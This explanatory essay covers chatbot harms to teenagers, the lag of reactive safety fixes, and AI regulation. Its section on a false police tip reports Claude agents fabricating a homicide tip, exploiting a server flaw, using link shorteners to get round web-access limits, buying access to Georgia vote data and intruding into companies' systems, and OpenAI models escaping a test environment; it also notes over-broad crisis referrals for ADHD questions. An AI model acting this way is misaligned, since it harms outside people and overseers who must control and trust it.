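A filter that checks one message at a time is fairly quick to build, but it can miss harm that develops slowly. Suppose it scores each message for risk from 0 to 1 and acts at 0.8. Over an afternoon of coursework, a student mentions sleeping badly, skipping meals, missing classes, avoiding friends and seeing no point in the degree. Each message scores 0.3, so the filter never acts.

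Adding up the scores would give 1.5 and trigger a response. But a contented user whose messages score 0.01 each would also reach 0.8 after 80 messages. The developer has to decide how long the system should keep a warning sign on record and how quickly the sign should lose weight. The developer also has to store sensitive information about people who may be perfectly well.

Peart and colleagues tested how models respond when signs of distress are spread across a conversation. Three mental health support workers helped them write nine scenarios involving depression, psychosis or domestic abuse, and two of the workers set the minimum acceptable response to each. In every scenario the user sent the same 21 messages asking for help with everyday tasks. Five signs of distress appeared either together in the last message or one at a time, in every fifth message. The table shows how often each model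 met the support workers' standard.

| Model | Signs in one message | Signs spread out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% |

The models had the whole conversation available, so missing information can't explain the drop. Most seem to have focused on the latest task. Developers therefore can't solve the problem just by giving the model a longer memory.

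The standard was demanding. GPT-5.5 at least suggested getting support in 71% of the spread-out conversations, but the support workers usually wanted a firmer response. The researchers also tested the models without the filters and memory that consumer products may have, so ChatGPT could perform better.

ChatGPT's break reminders may have a similar weakness, because they seem to depend on the length of a single chat. Common Sense Media saw only two reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts, both in chats of more than 150 messages. None appeared in three-hour sessions that testers split across several chats.

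### Matching the protection to the failure

Better filters would address only some of the harms to children that the press and public bodies have reported. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,331 incidents involving children and AI and identified the failure most directly connected to each. The table adds examples of protections that fit each kind of failure.

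| Main failure | Incidents | Examples of suitable protections |
|---|---|---|
| Design, setting or oversight | 779 (59%) | Companion features off by default for minors, checks on whole conversations |
| Misuse by people | 297 (22%) | Limits on making images of real people without their consent |
| Model error | 196 (15%) | Better testing, human confirmation before anyone acts on the output |
| Handling of private data | 59 (4%) | Deleting children's data when parents ask |

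In Almendralejo, Spain, students used an app to make fake nude images of their classmates. The girls in the pictures had never used the app, so the protection had to be in the image tool rather than in parental controls on their accounts. At a school near Baltimore, an AI weapons detector mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. A more accurate detector would make such mistakes rarer, but a person checking the image first could have stopped this one from becoming dangerous.

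Jiao and colleagues classify Sewell Setzer's case as a failure of over-reliance or misleadingly humanlike design. They argue that months of conversation can end in harm even if no single reply breaks a rule, so they recommend safety checks on whole sessions, ways for parents to see what is happening, and mandatory escalation in a crisis.

The researchers call their findings about failures provisional because the people classifying the incidents agreed with each other only moderately. Journalists also report sudden, visible harms more often, so the collection probably understates slow ones such as emotional dependence.

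### Fixes narrower than the danger

The best-known chatbot lawsuits concern suicide, and chatbots have improved most clearly at handling explicit talk of it. Common Sense Media (2025) reported in November that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI had improved in this area but consistently failed to recognise other mental health conditions affecting young people.

The group's 2026 test of ChatGPT for Teens showed a similar gap. When prompts called for a crisis resource, ChatGPT named a hotline in 77% of replies about suicide and self-harm, but in only 32% of those about psychosis and 3% of those about depression.

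Lawsuits and laws may encourage this narrowness. Peart and colleagues note that the New York and California laws require a response when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm, which leaves out distress that emerges indirectly. A rule for an explicit statement is much easier for a company to write, test and defend in court than a rule for five passing remarks. But explicit statements are also the easiest to detect, so a company that had never faced a lawsuit might start with them too.

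Narrow fixes can come to cover more risks over time. OpenAI extended its alerts from suicide and self-harm to violence, and then to eating disorders. ChatGPT also named a hotline in 58% of the relevant replies about substance use after the August launch, up from 4%.

### Improvements and side effects

In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5 followed the company's rules for conversations about delusions, psychosis and mania 93% of the time, up from 27%, one of the largest gains the company reported. Peart and colleagues caution that the distress in those tests is explicit.

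Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, provide evidence from outside the company. They ran 14 scripted conversations five times each with GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, and scored 2,100 replies. The average score for detecting a crisis rose from 8.41 out of 10 with GPT-4o to 9.20 with GPT-5-mini. The gap was much larger in a conversation where a 17-year-old disclosed self-harm. GPT-4o's score fell to 3.6 early in that conversation, while GPT-5-mini's stayed at 7.8 or higher. However, the scores came from an automated tool owned by the first author's company, and nobody had yet checked them against clinicians' ratings.

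GPT-5-mini, the newer model, detected danger more reliably than GPT-4o but was more likely to give advice that should come from a professional. Its average score for avoiding unsafe advice was 9.28, compared with 9.70 for GPT-4o, and it scored two points lower in a conversation about panic attacks.

Replacing a model can also upset people who relied on it for support. After OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o, thousands of users protested that newer models had lost their empathy. Keeman and Keeman found no significant difference in empathy scores, but people who feel they have lost a familiar source of comfort may still stop asking for help.

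Some protections are too broad. Google's early SafeSearch, for example, hid the website of the US Congress. ChatGPT gave a crisis resource in reply to 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), though the psychiatrists working with Common Sense Media thought none of the prompts needed one. Teenagers who see such referrals too often may ignore them when they need help.

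Evidence that children are better off overall is much harder to find than evidence about individual features. In Britain, Internet Matters (2026) reports that 75% of children say they have experienced harm online, a share broadly stable since 2022. The survey covers many kinds of harm, and the Online Safety Act's child protection codes took effect only in July 2025, so this figure can't show that the new protections have failed.

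Parental monitoring can damage a teenager's trust and may be especially hard on LGBTQ+ teenagers who depend on online support, according to the California State Assembly. One of the four invented teenagers in Common Sense Media's test of the alerts was a girl who lived with an abusive father and feared what he would do if ChatGPT contacted him. The group counted the missing alert as a failure, but for a real girl in her position, an alert to her father might have been more dangerous than no alert.

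## What the pattern implies for more capable AI systems

After teenagers died, Character.AI and OpenAI could change their chatbots because there were chat logs, the families could sue, and the companies still controlled the products. Later users benefited from at least some of the changes. More capable AI systems may cause harms that leave less evidence or do too much damage the first time for anyone to learn from them.

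### What reactive protection needs

Fixing harms after they occur works only if somebody notices the harm and traces it to a product. The first cases must also be small enough for society to survive. The harm must be likely to happen again, since otherwise the fix protects nobody, and the fix must arrive before the harm spreads too far.

The table applies these conditions to three hazards. One involves AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks themselves, for example by browsing websites, filling in forms or running programs.

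| Condition | Emotional dependence on a chatbot | An agent acting on outside websites | Help with a biological attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | Often not, because it grows slowly and in private | Mainly in the developer's own logs | The outbreak would be, but the preparations might not |
| Traceable to a product | Partly, through chat logs | Usually, if the developer keeps logs | Doubtful |
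| Small enough to survive | Yes for society, not for every user | Yes so far | Perhaps not |
| Likely to recur | Yes | Yes | Possibly, but in a different form |
| Fixable before it spreads | Partly | Often, by blocking the action | Not by changing the model |

Meeting the third condition doesn't make the reactive approach fair to the people harmed first, because a teenager's death is a permanent loss to the family even though society survives it. The approach also has a practical weakness with emotional dependence, which is hard to see from outside. When a user gradually stops seeing friends, journalists have nothing to report and lawyers have little to sue over. This may be one reason chatbots have improved most at handling explicit talk of suicide.

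Agents are easier to correct, because a developer can record everything they do and change every copy of the model at once. But all the copies share the same flaws. Suppose a flaw causes one incident in the first week, and the number doubles each week as more customers use the agent. The flaw will have caused seven incidents if the developer fixes it after three weeks, and 4,095 if the fix takes 12 weeks.

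A biological attack could fail to meet any of the conditions. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States, and the FBI took almost seven years to name a suspect. An attack with AI help could be as hard to trace, because the attacker might have used several models. It could also kill far more people if the disease spread from person to person. Fixing the model afterwards wouldn't stop an outbreak, and a developer that has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, can't take them back.

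### The false police tip

On 18 July 2026 a small Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It wrote that it might have information about a case and claimed to have seen "someone matching the description" nearby, although the website gave no description. Anthropic had set the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. It had told the model not to log in, enter personal data or buy anything, but had not ruled out submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

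According to the website's records, the tip went into spam and never reached the police. The police learned of it on 7 October, 81 days later, when Anthropic told them, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026). They called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Two days later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described the tip and several other episodes. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and used link-shortening services to get round limits on its web access. According to Kanchwala's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Paywall To Pull Georgia Vote-Count Data Without Authorisation*, Claude had also obtained a digital token to query vote totals that the state of Georgia normally sells, though it didn't reach any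 voter registration records. Anthropic said the cases it had found had "minimal real-world impact". It switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch such behaviour.

No lawsuit is known to have brought these cases to light. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the operator of one link-shortening service contacted Anthropic, but that most of the cases surfaced in a review of transcripts, the records of what the model did, which the company began in July. A disclosure by OpenAI had prompted the review. OpenAI said its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and four other organisations, according to Digital Trends' *AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI were caught breaking the rules again*. Anthropic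 then found that Claude had gained unauthorised access to three companies' systems.

Even Anthropic's deliberate search of about 141,000 transcripts missed an intrusion. In August, while assembling records for METR, a group that evaluates AI models, the company noticed a set of transcripts that the search had left out. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this set contained a fourth intrusion, which had happened in January, at least six months earlier. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. The wider search found nothing else as serious.

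In all four intrusions, a configuration error had connected the model to the real internet during a cybersecurity test, although its instructions described a simulation. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access. In nine of 43 test runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI no longer provides internet access by default in these tests.

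Rijo points out that Anthropic didn't say in its October report how many incidents it had found or in what share of runs they occurred. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the behaviour is becoming rarer.

Agents meet the conditions in the table fairly well once somebody investigates. The model was identifiable from the logs, the damage was small, and Anthropic could cut off internet access immediately. But that remedy works much better for a test than for a product, because customers buy agents largely to do things online. Testing a model without internet access also reveals less about how it will behave online.

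A longer-lasting fix has to distinguish harmful actions from useful ones. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, by the end of August the company had built a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment and alerts a person. The company says its newer tools blocked every case in the October report. That is encouraging, but the tools' designers already knew about those cases.

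### Learning from errors or preventing them

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Existential Risks* (2002) that "there is no opportunity to learn from errors" with events that would wipe out humanity or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. People developed their habits and institutions for handling risk through dangers that some of them survived, such as epidemics, wars and industrial accidents. Those habits could fail against a danger that nobody survives. Bostrom concluded that societies must anticipate such threats and accept the burden of preventing them, even though some precautions will turn out to have been unnecessary.

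Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist, had made the opposing case in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He distinguished anticipation (predicting and preventing specific dangers) from resilience (coping with dangers after they appear). He argued that people are bad at predicting which dangers will matter, so a society that relies on anticipation uses much of its resources on the wrong ones and has less left for dangers it didn't predict. Requiring proof of safety before anyone may try something also prevents people from learning what only experience can teach, including how to make things safer. He thought a society could avoid larger errors by accepting many small ones.

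Wildavsky accepted that anticipation makes sense when people can predict a danger well and know how to prevent it. Bostrom's argument concerns dangers that leave no chance to recover from a first mistake. Both can therefore be right about different hazards, and much of the dispute is about which description fits advanced AI.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan lean towards societal resilience in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), calling it the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI to be transformative, but think the pace of human and organisational change will limit how fast its effects arrive, leaving time to adapt.

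*AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives an example of poor foresight. A sepsis prediction tool from Epic, a health software company, seemed highly accurate in internal tests. In hospitals, it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. The problem was discovered only after it had affected patients, and it could be discovered only because hospitals could compare the tool's predictions with which patients became ill.

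Societies can build resilience before harm occurs. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) describes measures that help people avoid, defend against and recover from harmful uses of AI. Faster outbreak detection, for instance, would help whichever model an attacker had used, without anyone first tracing the attack to a product. But a government has to set up that detection before the outbreak, so resilience against a very large danger also requires foresight, though the forecast can be less specific. Anthropic (2026) combined the two approaches in a policy framework that June, with safety tests for developers and public investment to make biological and cyber attacks harder to carry out.

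### The evidence dilemma

Governments have to decide whether to act on AI hazards before they know which ones are real. The *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this the evidence dilemma. Measures taken early on weak evidence may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but governments that wait for strong evidence may be unprepared for a sudden advance in AI.

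A simplified calculation shows why the size of the harm matters so much. Suppose a safeguard costs $30 million and would prevent a certain harm completely. There is a 10% chance that the danger is real, and a year of research would settle the question. If the danger is real, there is a 5% chance that the harm happens during that year. With L as the harm in millions of dollars, the expected cost to society of waiting is

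0.1 × (30 + 0.05 × L)

because society pays for the safeguard only if the danger proves real, but risks the harm in the meantime.

| Size of the harm | Expected cost of acting now | Expected cost of waiting a year | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $30 million | $8 million | Wait |
| $5.4 billion | $30 million | $30 million | Either |
| $100 billion | $30 million | $503 million | Act now |

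Poor foresight, which is Wildavsky's objection, raises the threshold for acting early in this calculation, but acting early can still be cheaper. If the early safeguard has only a one in ten chance of addressing the danger, and society must buy another when it fails, acting now is cheaper only when the harm exceeds about $59 billion.

Bostrom's extreme case doesn't fit in the table, since no sum of money represents human extinction and nobody would be left to buy the safeguard afterwards. The calculation also assumes that a year of research settles the question, but years of use haven't settled it for emotional dependence.

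### Would a limited disaster be enough?

Some people expect a warning shot, a limited AI disaster serious enough that governments and companies would act to prevent a larger one. If they are right, a mainly reactive approach to safety might still protect society from the worst outcomes.

Limited disasters have sometimes had this effect. In 1937 a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people in the United States. The next year Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. The deaths helped to pass the law, but people had already spent years drafting it, and a bill to reform drug law had been before Congress since 1933. This suggests that a limited disaster has more effect when a workable proposal is ready.

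The history of consumer AI gives less reason for confidence. Only about one in ten of the incidents that Xiao and colleagues studied led to a known change in a system's design. Companies also tended to fix the particular danger in the news, such as explicit talk of suicide, and did less about related ones like depression. If companies responded the same way to an AI-assisted cyberattack, they might strengthen protections against hacking and leave those against biological misuse unchanged.

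The intrusions of summer 2026 are a mild test of this pattern. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups wrote to Senate leaders, citing these incidents and whistleblowers' accounts as reasons for binding safety standards and mandatory independent audits. The companies and AISI changed how they run tests. According to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), the White House responded to the episodes on government websites by directing AI companies to secure their systems.

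But at the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was still offering Congress only an early outline of possible legislation. The incidents had so far led mostly to voluntary changes and action by the White House. Four months is a short time for Congress, though, and nobody had died, so the incidents may have been too small to test the argument properly.

A warning shot is useful only if it is large enough to persuade people who have commercial reasons to disagree, yet small enough to recover from. Investigators must be able to show that AI made a difference, which may be hard for the same reasons that families have found it hard to prove that a chatbot contributed to a death. The warning must also come early, because if AI capabilities advance quickly, a much worse disaster may follow the first limited one before a legislature can act.

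People may also learn the wrong lesson. When a danger causes no injury, as with the police tip, some will take it as a warning and others as evidence that existing protections are adequate. Anyone whose safety plan depends on a warning shot is also accepting that people might die in it.

### Safeguards that came before an attack

AI companies have introduced some protections without waiting for harm to occur. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of protections under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own commitment to match stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. Some make the model's weights harder to steal, and others limit the model's help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

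Anthropic hadn't determined whether the model needed these protections and described them as precautionary and provisional. Zvi agreed with the precaution in *Claude 4 You*, a commentary on the release, reasoning that if a model might need the safeguards soon, it needs them now.

Two months later OpenAI did much the same for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could browse the web and carry out tasks. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it treated the product as highly capable in biology and chemistry and added safeguards such as automated monitoring of conversations about biology.

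No attack with help from either company's models was publicly known at the time, so these protections were anticipatory. They don't prove that the companies would have acted without outside pressure, because biological weapons were already a familiar danger and leading AI companies had promised the White House in 2023 to test for biological risks. No one can say whether the safeguards have stopped an attack, because a prevented attack would leave nothing to count.

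Even so, they came at a much earlier stage of the danger than most protections for teenagers did. OpenAI's came three months before the company said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests, by which time millions of people had been confiding in chatbots for years.

The effect on product use is probably a large part of the reason. Anthropic expected its new safeguards to make Claude refuse questions only on "a very narrow set of topics", so hardly any customers would notice. Google's early crisis hotline numbers were similar in this respect. By contrast, making teenagers' accounts private or barring them from a chatbot reduces use of the main product, as Meta's growth team predicted.

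A model's biological knowledge is also easier to test before release. Experts can check its answers without anybody getting hurt, whereas emotional dependence builds up over weeks and varies between people. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 describes a wide range of tests that the company ran under its scaling policy before release. The policy set out in advance which results would require stronger protections. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is known to have had a comparable threshold for emotional dependence. The difficulty of testing explains only part of this difference, since OpenAI could have simulated long conversations with a distressed user.

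The beliefs of the people who build these systems may have contributed too. Many researchers joined Anthropic and OpenAI because they worried about catastrophes. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says that many recruits chose Anthropic for its responsible practices, and that rivals became interested in those practices after hearing this from candidates they had lost. Amodei has an obvious interest in this account, but it describes a plausible way for a protection to spread without a lawsuit. Fear of liability explains less, since a company can't pay out more than it has, however large the disaster.

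If companies took these precautions mainly because they cost little, the examples are weak evidence about whether companies would take more expensive ones. A filter for a few dangerous topics barely affects sales, but delaying a model for months while rivals release theirs could lose a company many customers. Instagram's history suggests that companies postpone protections that could drive customers away.

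### Proposals for acting earlier

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is meant to produce evidence before a disaster occurs. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes it as a response to the evidence dilemma. Under the law, companies that build the most capable models design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies can check their claims. New York and Illinois have also passed laws covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

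Ziosi and colleagues say that California needs to go beyond SB 53 by building more capacity to evaluate models and making sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The false police tip illustrates the second problem. SB 53 gives companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but its definition mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic dangers, so the tip probably wouldn't qualify. The 15 days also start when the company discovers the incident, so the deadline does nothing about an intrusion that goes unnoticed in the logs for six months.

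To learn from small errors, as Wildavsky recommended, regulators would need to hear about near misses too. American pilots can report theirs confidentially to NASA, and the aviation regulator generally doesn't penalise them for unintentional mistakes they report. A similar arrangement for AI companies could reduce their fear that looking for problems will help a future plaintiff. But somebody would have to sort the reports. In its search, Anthropic flagged 9.2 million transcripts for a second look and found no further serious cases among them.

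Other proposals would let the government stop a dangerous product before the public can use it. In June 2026, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei compared AI with cars, aircraft and drugs, and called for rigorous tests of the most capable models. He wrote that models that fail high safety standards should have their release blocked or reversed, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

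Epic's sepsis tool is a good reason to doubt how much such tests can reveal. The incidents at Anthropic suggest another limit. They happened during the company's own tests and internal work, and one involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. A check just before release comes too late to prevent harms that a model causes during development.

State laws exempt companies with annual revenue below $500 million from some of their rules. According to Lawfare, startups dispute that these exemptions spare them extra work. If they are right, rules written for the largest companies could make it harder for others to compete with those companies.

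Amodei's plan of 30 November 2026 applies to earlier stages of development and has five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, independent evaluators working inside the companies, limits on how fast AI can help build better AI, and measures to pace the most advanced development. Amodei suggests that a company might wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still considers a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. Anthropic has voluntarily begun working with embedded evaluators.

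Critics object to the plan from opposite directions. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that it has met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes the rules to suit itself (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026). A company that already meets the standards it proposes stands to gain if its rivals have to catch up. That gives legislators a reason to examine the details, but it doesn't show that the standards are wrong.

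ARI and its allies worry more about weak rules. Their September letter asked Congress to let the government, rather than companies, set the standards, and to leave states free to go further. A developer's blueprint from June would instead write the main state laws on advanced AI into federal law and then stop states from adding their own, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). One national standard would be simpler to follow. But it was states that sued Meta and passed the first laws on companion chatbots, so stopping them from acting could remove some of the pressure that has led to protections so far.

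A waiting period also helps only if somebody finds the problem before the wait ends. The false police tip came to light within 81 days, so a 90-day wait would have been just long enough. The January intrusion took at least six months to find, and Anthropic noticed it only because it was gathering records for an outside evaluator. This is an argument for putting evaluators inside the companies as well as making the companies wait.
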